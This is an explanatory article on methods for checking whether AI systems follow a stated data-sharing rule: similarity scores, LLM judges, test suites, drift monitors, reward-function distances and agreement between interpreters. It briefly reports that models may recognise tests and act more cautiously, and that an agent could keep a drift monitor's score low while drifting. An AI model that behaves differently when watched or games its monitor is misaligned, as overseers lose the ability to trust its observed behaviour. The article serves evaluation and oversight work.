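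Some of the judge's scores are questionable. It gave a 4 to "Internet memes" when the true topic was "Expanding Brain", which is one particular meme. It also gave a 4 to "science" and "statistics", which are much broader than the true topics. This may be reasonable for guessing topics, but a judge that scored broader descriptions of a rule the same way would give C a high score, because "agreed" is broader than "agreed in writing".

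Another weakness of the rescaled embedding scores is that they depend on the lowest and highest cosines in the sample. Adding one guess with a much lower cosine than the others would raise every existing score except the highest, even though the texts had not changed. A cut-off of 3 on this scale could therefore accept an output in one batch and reject the same output in another.

### The dispute over generic similarity scores

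Some practitioners advise against judging AI products by general-purpose similarity scores. *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), part of an online guide to evaluation, says that such scores are not useful in most applications. The guide recommends studying the product's actual errors first and then writing a pass-or-fail check for each kind. For example, if an assistant for estate agents suggests a viewing that isn't available, ordinary code can detect the error by checking the calendar. If it confuses two types of client, an LLM judge can detect that. A similarity score would miss both errors, because the faulty message may look almost exactly like a correct one.

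The same argument applies to R. The company already knows which errors it fears, and a cosine of 0.93 doesn't show whether any of them occurred. Cost is also a weaker reason to prefer generic scores than it used to be. Chandak and colleagues found that having a model compare an answer with the reference adds little to the cost of producing the answer.

The cost of calling a judge still matters when the number of comparisons grows quickly. Cespedes and colleagues had 200 video clips and wanted to show people only the 20 on which AI models disagreed most. With ten models and 20 questions per clip, comparing every pair of answers would take 180,000 calls to a judge. They instead converted the answers to embeddings, measured how widely these spread for each clip, and picked from the clips with the widest spread. An occasional wrong score does little harm here, because it only changes which clips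 people see.

hamel.dev also accepts similarity scores for search and for measuring how varied a set of outputs is, so the dispute is mostly about whether a score should decide if an output is acceptable. The experiment by Goel and colleagues illustrates another legitimate use, as a cross-check on a judge's average results.

Even when similarity is used only as a filter, it can discard something important. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can answer questions about long records of their own actions. Similarity search often missed the necessary evidence, which might be a line of code or a table entry that looks little like the question. A system Zhao and colleagues built, which also traces causes and searches for keywords, outperformed the strongest existing one. Because the new system changed several things at once, the gain doesn't show how much of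 the problem was due to similarity search.

If the company uses similarity as a first filter for restatements of R, a person should read a random sample of the rejected outputs, because those outputs never reach the judge and it can't correct wrong rejections.

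## Comparing a stated rule with what a system does

To find out whether an AI system follows R, the company has to compare a sentence with a record of actions, and someone must first put the two in a common form. Suppose the system handled 1,000 requests for customer files last month, with these invented results.

| Action | Requests |
|---|---|
| Sent records with the customer's written consent | 880 |
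| Declined | 100 |
| Sent records without written consent | 20 |

The record includes the consent on file at the time of each decision. If the log listed only "sent" and "declined", no method could find the 20 breaches.

There are four ways to bring R and the record into a common form, and each loses something.

| Common form | What the company compares | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Words | a description of the actions with R | whatever the description leaves out |
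| Test cases | the system's decisions with the decisions R requires | situations for which nobody wrote a case |
| Frequencies | the observed share of each action with the expected share | the circumstances and seriousness of each action |
| Reward functions | numbers for what R values with numbers for what the system pursues | certainty, because someone has to guess at least one set of numbers |

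### Describing the actions in words

A summary of the record might read: "The system sends customer records to outside firms when the customer has agreed in writing, and otherwise declines." This matches R and is true of 980 of the 1,000 requests. An LLM judge given only the summary would accept it, because the summary omits the 20 breaches.

Describing each action separately is safer, for example: "The system sent a customer's records to an outside firm. The customer had agreed by phone." A judge or an entailment model can check each description against R, provided the description states the form of consent.

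Borigi, Lindner and colleagues, in *The Alignment Gate*, compare categories instead of sentences and check each action before the system takes it. Small language models assign the user's request to one of 250 categories of intent and each planned step to one of 217 categories of instruction. ChatGPT scored every pair of intent and instruction in advance, from 0 to 100, for how likely the instruction is to come from the intent. The cut-off for each intent is the mean or the median of its scores, whichever is lower. For the intent "update information", the mean is 62.48 and the median is 81.42, so the cut-off is 62.48. The gate therefore allows "check feasibility" (91.87) and blocks "log user activity" (12.01).

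These scores measure how plausibly a step belongs to a request, not whether a rule permits it. A company that needs logs for its auditors, for example, would not want the gate to block logging. The cut-off is also relative and never exceeds the median score, so for every intent the gate allows at least about half of all instruction categories, unless many scores are tied.

Borigi and colleagues present the gate as a feasibility test and acknowledge that it treats each step in isolation. But whether a plan complies with R depends on the order of its steps. A plan to get written consent and then send the records complies, but a plan to send the records and then get consent does not, even though both contain the same categories.

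### Turning the rule into test cases

The company can run the system on many decided cases, such as "customer agreed by phone only: not allowed", and count the violations. Wording matters much less here, because the result depends on whether the system sent the file.

The violation rate depends on which cases the company counts. In last month's record, 20 violations in 1,000 requests is a rate of 2%. But the system could break R only when the customer had not signed. If all 100 declined requests lacked written consent, there were 120 such cases, and the system broke R in 20 of them, or 16.7%. If more customers sign next month, the 2% rate will fall even if the system behaves as before, so the 16.7% rate is the better one to track. The company should also count unnecessary refusals, since a system that declines every request never breaks R.

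### Auditing models against published guidelines

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked AI models against their developers' published guidelines. They took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, a Google research chatbot, and turned each statement into test cases.

1. GPT-4.1 proposed scenarios in which the statement would matter. For an instruction to be "rationally optimistic", one scenario was a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement.
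2. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts for each scenario. A judge model scored the results from 1 to 5, and these scores guided the search for further prompts.
3. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly across the scores so that they would draw out both compliant and non-compliant responses. They checked a small random sample by hand.
4. Sixteen models from six developers answered all 2,360 prompts.
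5. A judge model saw the statement, examples of compliance and violation, and each response. It returned true or false, with an explanation and a confidence score.

The main result is what Ahmed and colleagues call three-way consistency, in which the developer's own model answers the prompts and judges the answers against the developer's guidelines. They consider this a minimum standard because a developer's model should at least satisfy the guidelines when the developer's own model is the judge.

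| Developer | Statements | Prompts | Share judged compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 0.816 |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 0.759 |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 0.64 |

A lenient judge could inflate its own developer's score. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also averaged the verdicts of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the scores were similar.

The researchers chose prompts to produce a mixture of results, so the shares do not measure how often the models break their guidelines in ordinary use. The ranking of developers is also hard to interpret, because the test used different guidelines for each developer's models. The Sparrow rules come from a 2022 research paper that predates the Gemini models in the test, so Google's low score may reflect the choice of reference more than the models' compliance. Developers have since replaced all these models, which date from 2024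 and 2025. The journal version, published under the same title (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2026), again covers 16 models and reports gaps of up to 20% between developers.

Results for single statements are more informative than overall scores. Under one statement in OpenAI's guidelines, refusals should be about one sentence long and shouldn't preach. Anthropic's models complied with the guidelines better overall than OpenAI's own models, but they did badly on this statement because many of their refusals were long and could sound judgemental.

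Most models also scored low on a statement about preventing imminent harm, under which the assistant should try to prevent harm but give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. In one example, the judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the statement's narrow wording but missed its intent, and that the wording should be more precise.

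A violation count alone therefore can't show whether the system, the judge or the rule is at fault. Suppose an ambulance firm asks for an unconscious customer's allergies and the system sends them. This breaches R, and a judge should report it. It is up to the company to decide whether R needs an exception for emergencies.

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, instead uses the safety policies that models themselves state as the reference. This makes an audit possible even when a developer has published no guidelines. But a model could follow its stated policy exactly and still break R if that policy differs from R.

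### Test cases with tools

The SpecEval prompts ask for a written reply, whereas R is about sending files. A model might write that it would refuse such a request and then send the file when it has a tool to do so. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source auditing tool, can test the model's actions more directly. An auditor model converses with the model under test, creates imitation tools and simulates their results, and a judge model then scores the transcript. For R, the auditor could provide a tool for sending files and a consent register containing only a note of a phone call.

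The violation rate in simulated cases could be lower than in real use. Anthropic warns that many capable models can recognise when someone is testing them and may then act more cautiously. The company should therefore also check a sample of real requests, particularly those where the customer had not signed.

### Comparing the frequencies of actions

Counting how often a system takes each action requires no judge and works on any number of records. The usual way to compare the observed shares with the expected ones is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let p be the expected share of an action, q its observed share and m the average of the two. Then

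JS = ½ × (sum over actions of p × log₂(p/m)) + ½ × (sum over actions of q × log₂(q/m)),

where an action with a share of 0 adds nothing to that sum. The result is in bits. It is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no action in common.

Suppose the company expects the system to send records with written consent in 90% of cases and to decline in 10%. The table compares what the system did last month with what it did in another month, also invented.

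| | Send with written consent | Decline | Send without consent | Divergence from expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Last month | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Another month | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.047 |

For last month, the average shares are 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, so

½ × (0.90 log₂(0.90/0.89) + 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.10)) ≈ 0.0073,

½ × (0.88 log₂(0.88/0.89) + 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.10) + 0.02 log₂(0.02/0.01)) ≈ 0.0028,

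and the total is about 0.010 bits. In the other month, the system broke no rule. Perhaps fewer customers had signed, so it correctly declined more requests. Yet that month scores more than four times as high as the month with 20 breaches.

This happens because an action with an expected share of 0 adds exactly half its observed share to the divergence, so a 2% rate of unlawful transfers adds only 0.01 bits. The formula treats all actions alike, even forbidden ones. The company should count forbidden actions separately and use the divergence only to measure changes among permitted ones.

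Frequencies also don't show which request led to which decision. If the system declined 100 customers who had signed, the shares would be the same as if it had declined 100 who hadn't. R implies only that the share of unlawful transfers should be 0. The expected 90% and 10% must come from past records or a forecast, so the comparison is partly with the company's expectations about its customers.

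Nomotic's *Semantic Drift Detection*, the documentation for a monitoring product, applies the divergence to individual words in an instruction. For "research", the company might expect 90% reads and 10% queries. If an agent told to research flights starts booking them, its actions under that word will move away from the expected shares. The score for each word weights the divergence in actions at 0.6 and the divergence in targets, such as the databases the agent used, at 0.4.

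Nomotic classifies an overall score below 0.05 as no drift. Both months in the table score below that, even without the weights. Suppose the company monitored R this way, with the divergence in bits and no change in targets. If the system sent records without consent in 15% of cases and lawful transfers fell to 75%, the score would be 0.6 × 0.080, or 0.048, which is still below the threshold. The product separately tracks changes in the outcomes of its governance checks, so users don't have to rely on this score to find breaches.

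### Expressing the rule as a reward function

A clean record may only mean that the system never had a chance to do anything wrong. Suppose the company prefers lawful transfers to refusals, and refusals to unlawful transfers, while the system prefers unlawful transfers to refusals. As long as every customer has signed, the system will do what the company wants. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) use an example of this form to argue for comparing preferences directly.

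The setting is reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a numerical reward it receives after each action. A reward function gives the reward for every combination of a situation s, an action a and the next situation s′. A policy determines which action the system takes in each situation. The best policy yields the highest total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1.

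Two reward functions can contain very different numbers and still have the same best policy. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ assigns a value to every situation and γ is the discount factor. For example, with no discount (γ = 1), shaping might add half a point when the system opens a customer's file and subtract half a point when it closes the file. The two changes cancel out, so the best policy stays the same.

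EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, removes such differences in two steps. The first step replaces each reward by

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where R is now the reward function and E is an average over randomly chosen situations S and S′ and actions A. The formula subtracts the average reward available from s and adds the discounted average available from s′, which cancels any shaping. The last term removes a constant. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions across a chosen set of situations and actions, and the distance is

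√((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that EPIC is a pseudometric, so two different reward functions can be at distance zero. This is useful here because equivalent reward functions should be at distance zero, just as R and its paraphrase A should be.

In the simplest case, the system faces the same situation every time and can always choose among the three actions. For example, a firm asks for a sample of customer files, and the system can send those of customers who signed, send those of other customers, or decline. The first step then only subtracts a constant, which doesn't affect the correlation. The rewards below are invented, and each action has equal weight.

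| Reward function | Send with written consent | Decline | Send without consent | EPIC distance from the company's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | 1 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| The same, doubled and raised by 3 | 5 | 3 | −17 | 0 |
| Mild penalty | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.43 |
| Consent ignored | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.84 |

The function with the mild penalty has the same best policy as the company's, but its distance is 0.43 because it ranks the other policies differently. Declining every request has a value of 0 under both functions. Sending half the files lawfully and half unlawfully is worse than declining under the company's function (−4.5) but better with the mild penalty (0.45).

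The distance depends heavily on the weights. If the company used the expected frequencies from the previous example, unlawful transfers would have a weight of 0. The function that ignores consent would then be at a distance of 0 from the company's, because the two differ only on those transfers. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend covering all realistic situations. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that, with such broad coverage, EPIC may evaluate a learned reward function in situations unlike any in its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

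### What a small reward distance guarantees

Regret is the reward that someone loses, by their own reward function, when a system optimises a different one. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the reward function, and K measures how well the chosen weights cover what the best policies do. The bound goes to zero with the distance, but it can be very loose. With ten situations, three actions and equal weights, K is guaranteed only to be no more than 10² × 3 = 300. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.95, a distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 960. No policy could lose more than 40 anyway.

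Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Gleave is one of the co-authors. A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. It removes potential shaping, as EPIC does, and also any difference in how a reward depends on the outcome of an action, as long as the average for the action stays the same. A certain reward of 1 therefore counts the same as an even chance of 2 or 0.
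2. It divides each adjusted reward function by its size, so that scale makes no difference.
3. It measures the distance between the results, for example as the straight-line distance.

The distance is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies in the same order. For any distance d in this family, there are positive constants L and U such that

L × range × d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × range × d.

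The range is the difference between the best and the worst total reward that any policy can achieve. The worst case covers every switch from one policy to another that the second reward function rates at least as high. If U were 2, a distance of 0.05 would mean a loss of at most 10% of the range.

EPIC has no such upper bound. Its own bound uses the size of the reward function, which can be large even if the choice of policy makes little difference to the total reward. It has no lower bound either, and Gleave and colleagues had argued that no reward distance can have one in arbitrary environments. They describe a case where the next situation is always random, so no action affects what comes later, and every policy earns the same. STARC avoids this problem by measuring the distance for one particular environment, so the distance may change when the environment does.

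Skalse and colleagues tested the distances in small simulated environments with 32 situations and four actions. Across 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same formulas for size and distance. In a simulated robot-arm task, the STARC distance put four altered reward functions in the expected order. But its estimate of the distance between the original reward and a shaped version was 0.90, when the true distance is 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to the estimation method, which turns all noise into extra distance. A cut-off derived from the theory would have failed on those estimates.

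### When no reward function is known

Neither distance applies directly to R and a deployed language model. R is a sentence that doesn't specify how bad an unlawful transfer is relative to how good a lawful one is. Someone would have to choose a ratio, such as ten or a thousand, and the table shows that this choice changes the distance.

Finding a reward function for the model is harder. Even if its developer used one in training, the model may have learned to pursue something else. Researchers can try to infer a reward function from behaviour, but Gleave and colleagues note that many different functions lead to the same behaviour. If every customer signed during a given month, a record with no violations fits both the company's function and the one that ignores consent. A test case with an unsigned customer would distinguish between the two without the need to estimate a reward function.

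Gleave and colleagues accept that a true reward function is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward functions learned by different methods, reasoning that a large cluster of similar ones is more likely to be right. That might help a developer who trains models on several learned versions of R, though all of them could share the same mistake.

### Drift from an initial instruction

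An agent that works through many steps can gradually move away from its instructions. One way to measure this is to represent the agent's current state as a vector, x, and compare it with the initial state, x₀:

drift = 1 − cos(x, x₀).

*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) uses this formula to diagnose what happened in an experiment. The agent's alarm uses a different signal, the mismatch between expected and retrieved evidence, averaged over the last three steps.

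The two can move in opposite directions. In this invented example, the agent starts at (1, 0) and then keeps retrieving passages about an unrelated subject, at (0, 1). At each step, its state moves 35% of the way towards (0, 1).

| Steps | State | Drift from the start | Mismatch with the next passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.65, 0.35) | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 3 | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.65 | 0.06 |
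| 5 | (0.12, 0.88) | 0.87 | 0.01 |

After five steps, the agent's expectations have adapted to the wrong subject, so they exactly match what it finds. An operator who saw only the mismatch would think the problem had resolved itself.

Or observed this pattern in a controlled test with 120 episodes of 30 steps each. The agent answered questions by retrieving passages, and from step 5 Or sent it passages for a different question. The passages were real, but nobody had optimised the agent, a simple test bed, to answer the questions. The basic version settled on the wrong subject and looked stable even though its distance from the original task was large. A version with the alarm and a recovery procedure detected the problem in 79.2% of episodes, after 7.8 steps on average, and stayed closer to the task. It fully recovered in only 3% of the episodes where it detected the problem.

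For R, drift from the initial instruction is at best a warning sign. A long task may legitimately move on to other subjects, which raises the drift without any breach. The cosine also has the same weaknesses here as it has for texts, so an agent whose working instruction had changed from R to B could still measure as very close to where it started.

### Drift that breaks no rule

A system can also change a great deal without taking any forbidden action. Suppose the company approved an agent that mostly answered questions about customer files and occasionally sent a file to an outside firm. A year later, most of its actions are transfers to outside firms, each with written consent. Checks against R would find no violations, but the company might not have approved an agent that behaved this way.

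Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, argues that this limitation is built into any system that checks actions one at a time. If two records contain no forbidden action but only one fits the behaviour the company approved, the checks return "no violation" for both, so no calculation based on that result can distinguish them. Fernandez anticipates the objection that this is trivial because any summary loses information, and replies that stricter rules or finer risk scores wouldn't help either, since the monitor needs access to a description of the approved behaviour.

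The theorem's conditions are too broad, because they require only that the approved behaviour include some possible records and exclude others. If the company approves exactly the records that contain no forbidden action, the checks identify approved behaviour perfectly. The result therefore holds only if approval also depends on something the checks ignore, such as the mix of actions. Fernandez also says that every practical enforcement system he knows of checks actions individually, but an ordinary limit of 50 transfers a day depends on more than one action.

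R is a rule about individual transfers, so checking each transfer is enough to enforce it, as long as the check has access to the consent on file. Drift monitoring instead tests whether the system still does the job the company intended.

Fernandez's monitor records the agent's first 50 actions and keeps them as a fixed baseline. It then calculates

score = 0.40 × divergence + 0.35 × risk + 0.25 × delegation,

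where the divergence is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the baseline, risk is the average of preset risk values for the agent's actions, and delegation measures how far the length of its chains of delegated tasks has moved from the baseline. The fixed baseline matters because a monitor that compares an agent with its own recent past adapts to gradual change. In one simulation, the score of such a monitor peaked at 0.388 and fell to 0.270 while the agent was still drifting.

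The score includes a risk term that is above zero even for an agent that hasn't changed, so it is not a pure distance. In the first 50 steps of one simulation, average risk was 0.248, which added 0.087 to the score.

The evidence comes from simulations and scripted runs.

| Test | What produced the actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of drift, 300 steps each | random draws from planned frequencies | score passed 0.20 at steps 130 to 258 |
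| The same, 1,000 steps each | random draws from planned frequencies | score passed 0.20 at steps 336 to 802 |
| Workflow software, 250 steps | a planned shift with a fixed random seed | score passed 0.30 nine steps after the shift |
| Agent software, six runs of 250 steps | a mock language model with planned frequencies | score passed 0.20 about 126 steps after drift began |

The checks found no violations in any of these runs, which Fernandez presents as confirmation of the theory. But the simulated agent could take only six actions, and neither of the two forbidden actions was among them, so the checks could not have found a violation. The runs show that the score rises when someone changes the frequencies on purpose, but not how often real agents drift in this way. Fernandez leaves tests with live language models to future work.

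Detection was also late in some runs. In one 300-step simulation, the share of low-risk actions was set to fall from 75% to 15%, beginning at step 50, but the score did not pass the 0.20 cut-off until step 256. If the share fell at a steady rate until the end of the run, it was already down to about 26% by then. A lower cut-off would detect the change sooner, but the score was already 0.15 over the first 50 steps, before the change began. Fernandez adds that an agent that actively kept its score low while drifting could escape detection.

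## Comparing two interpreters of the same rule

The two clerks described earlier disagree about whether ticking a box on a website counts as agreement in writing, so one sends the file and the other waits for a signed form. R doesn't settle the question. Checking their conduct against R doesn't settle it either, because whoever decides whether the first clerk broke the rule must also interpret it.

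The company can still measure how far apart the two readings are. The same method works for two AI systems, or for a system and the person responsible for it.

### Why restatements hide the disagreement

Suppose the company asks both clerks to put R in their own words, and each writes, "We need the customer's written consent before an outside firm gets the records." The restatements match because both repeat "written", the word the clerks understand differently. Asking them to define it reveals the difference only if they happen to think of ticked boxes. A clerk who answers "on paper or on screen, so that there's a record" still hasn't said whether a transcribed voicemail counts.

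People differ in this way over ordinary words too. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected similarity ratings and feature judgements for words in two domains. They grouped people with similar answers and used an estimator from ecology to infer how many versions of a concept exist. Ecologists need such estimators because a sample of animals rarely includes every species. Likewise, a handful of clerks may not cover every reading of R.

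Medical Xpress (2023) reports that participants in the study disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but they were divided on whether he is interesting. *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that people are unaware that others don't always share their concepts. A clerk who assumes that everyone understands "in writing" the same way has no reason to mention ticked boxes.

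### Choosing cases and collecting verdicts

Instead of asking for a restatement, the company can give both interpreters the same cases and ask for a decision on each.

| Case | Type |
|---|---|
| The customer signed a paper form naming the firm. | clear, permitted |
| The customer refused. | clear, forbidden |
| The customer ticked a box next to the firm's name. | borderline |
| The customer replied "ok" to a text message. | borderline |
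| The customer agreed by phone, and software transcribed the call. | borderline |

Clear cases can be used to check whether the interpreters understood the task, and borderline cases to find where their readings differ. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* describes a theory that people judge examples by their closeness to a prototype, so a blackbird is a more typical bird than a penguin. The typical written agreement is a form signed in ink, so one way to look for borderline cases is to remove its features one at a time (the ink, the paper, the signature, the customer's own words), making each case less typical than the last.

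Each case should state every fact that could matter. If a case doesn't say whether the text beside the box named the firm, one interpreter may assume it did and the other may assume it didn't. They would then disagree about the facts instead of the rule. The interpreters should decide separately, as with labelling a calibration set.

An AI system may give different verdicts on the same case from one run to the next, so the company should ask several times. Suppose the first system permits a case with probability p and the second with probability q. If the runs are independent, two verdicts from the first system match with probability p² + (1 − p)², and one verdict from each system match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Take the average of the two systems' agreement with themselves and subtract their agreement with each other. The result is exactly

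(p − q)².

If both systems permit the ticked box 70% of the time, they agree with each other in 58% of comparisons. Each also agrees with itself in 58%, so the difference between their average self-agreement and their agreement with each other is 0. Both are unreliable, but they don't differ in how they apply R. If one system always permits the ticked box and the other permits it 40% of the time, they agree with each other in 40% of comparisons, while their average self-agreement is 76%. The difference of 0.36 reflects a real difference in how they apply R.

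### A hundred cases

Suppose two interpreters decide 100 cases, and the company takes the majority verdict of each interpreter's repeated runs. The numbers are invented.

| | Second permits | Second forbids | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First permits | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| First forbids | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The two interpreters agree on 80 of 100 cases. Chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.675, so Cohen's kappa is (0.80 − 0.675)/(1 − 0.675), or about 0.38.

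Both figures depend on how many clear cases the company included. In the next table, the interpreters always disagree about the same 20 cases, and only the number of undisputed cases changes.

| Set of cases | Both permit | Both forbid | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 10 | 80% | 0.38 |
| Without 50 of the permitted cases | 20 | 10 | 60% | 0.20 |
| With 100 more permitted cases | 170 | 10 | 90% | 0.45 |
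| With 50 more permitted and 50 more forbidden cases | 120 | 60 | 90% | 0.78 |

The last two rows have the same agreement, but kappa is much higher when the clear cases are evenly divided. Adding clear cases, such as signed forms and flat refusals, can therefore produce a reassuring figure. The company should draw cases at random from real requests to estimate how often the difference will matter at work. To find out where the readings differ, it should use mostly borderline cases and report the results for each type separately.

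Neither figure shows which interpreter is more permissive. If each permitted ten cases that the other forbids, agreement would still be 80% and kappa would be 0.375. The company should therefore also report the two disagreement counts, 15 and 5. If the first interpreter is an AI system and the second is the privacy officer whose reading the company has adopted, the officer's decisions are the reference. The system's false acceptance rate is then 60% (15 of the 25 cases the officer forbids), and its false rejection rate is about 7% (5 of the 75 the officer permits).

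Reading the disputed cases also helps. If 14 of the 15 involve a ticked box, a single decision by the company would settle nearly all of them.

### Evaluators who read one specification differently

AI models often judge whether other models follow a set of guidelines, as in the SpecEval audit, and their verdicts depend on how they read those guidelines. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured this while looking for faults in the guidelines.

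One study generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. For example, a user wants a punchy paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The disagreement score for a request was the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever value divided them more. A disagreement score of at least 1.5 means that at least two models differed by 3 points or more on that value. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial divergence across most of the models.

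The twelve models came from four developers with different guidelines, so their differences are weak evidence about any one text. The comparison of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec is more useful. Three evaluators (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole specification and judged each answer. In the table, an answer fails if most evaluators called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

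| | 1,000 random requests | 1,000 requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All five models pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The first two rows are unsurprising, since five very different answers are unlikely to all comply. The last row matters more to Zhang and colleagues, who argue that if the answers cover many strategies and every one fails, the specification may be at fault. In some of the requests they read, helping could violate a safety restriction, while refusing violated an instruction to assume the user's best intentions. But some requests may be harder, which would raise both disagreement and failure. Even where the models disagreed strongly, at least one of the five passed in 94.9% of cases.

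The evaluators often disagreed. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of evaluators agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the answers, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42.

Claude and o3 disagreed on 32.5% of answers, and Claude flagged 12.6 percentage points more than o3, so Claude alone flagged about 22.5% of answers and o3 alone about 9.9%. Claude was stricter more than twice as often as o3, but making Claude more lenient across the board would not resolve the disagreement, because o3 was stricter on hundreds of answers.

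In one example, a model gave a parent the home-school science curriculum they had asked for, without evolution or climate change. o3 found no false statement in the answer, but Claude judged it inaccurate because it deliberately left out established theories. In another, a model explained how a bank might assess loans. Claude accepted this as an educational example, but o3 classed it as financial advice that needed a disclaimer. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the specification rather than oversights.

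These results all come from requests designed to be difficult, so the kappa of 0.42 doesn't show how often the evaluators would disagree about ordinary requests.

Agreement about compliance can also hide differences in behaviour. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative, but the evaluators passed every answer. Similarly, R permits transfers without requiring any, so two clerks who read it identically could still send very different numbers of files.

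### Rules that leave interpreters divided

Some rules divide interpreters far more than others. To find them, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) calculates the entropy of the interpreters' verdicts on each case. Semantic entropy is a similar measure for answers grouped by meaning. With five interpreters and logarithms to base 2, a unanimous verdict scores 0, a four-to-one split scores 0.72, and a three-to-two split scores 0.97. Like kappa, entropy doesn't show the direction of a disagreement, so four votes to permit and one to forbid score the same as the reverse.

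He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had five open models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those the share was above 85%. One of the two requires the response to "clearly recognize" a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Most conversations have little to do with either subject, so the models may have disagreed partly about whether the rules applied. Two of the five models are from the Qwen family and two are from Gemma, which could make the panel more uniform than five unrelated models.

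The study also offers a way to measure whether an interpreter leans towards a narrow reading of a rule, close to the literal text, or a broad one, guided by the rule's purpose. The researchers asked each model to judge conversations under both readings, kept those where the verdicts were opposite, and checked which verdict the model had given when not told which reading to use. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, though most leaned towards the narrow one on a few rules.

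The narrow reading of R might accept only words that the customer wrote, while the broad reading might accept anything that leaves lasting proof of consent, including a ticked box. If one system's own verdicts match the narrow reading and the other's match the broad one, the company has learned what the systems disagree about as well as how often they disagree.

He and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first leaves the rule unchanged and gives every interpreter an instruction on how to read it. They tested 12 such instructions, modelled on the principles judges use to interpret statutes, on the five most divisive rules and 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Many instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

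He and colleagues overstate the theoretical case for this remedy when they argue that narrowing the set of permitted reading strategies can never raise the entropy. Suppose ten of 12 strategies permit a transfer and two forbid it, which gives an entropy of 0.65. If the company then allows only four strategies, two from each side, the entropy rises to 1. Narrowing is certain to work only if the remaining strategies all lead to the same verdict. They do acknowledge that not every instruction reduced disagreement in practice.

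The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. One model acts as 12 interpreters, each with a different reading strategy, while a program revises the wording to reduce their disagreement. In its general form, the method seeks the wording that produces the least disagreement on its most divisive case, with a penalty for undesirable changes such as excessive length. He et al. report that rewriting also made verdicts significantly more consistent.

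A revision can make interpreters agree more often while changing the rule itself. "No customer's records may go to any outside firm" would produce near-perfect agreement, but it would also ban lawful transfers. A better revision of R would add: "A ticked box next to the firm's name counts as writing. A recording or transcript of speech does not." The company should then run the clear cases again to check that their verdicts haven't changed. It should also include people among the interpreters, because staff may still disagree about wording that one model reads consistently.

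### Cases that differ by a word

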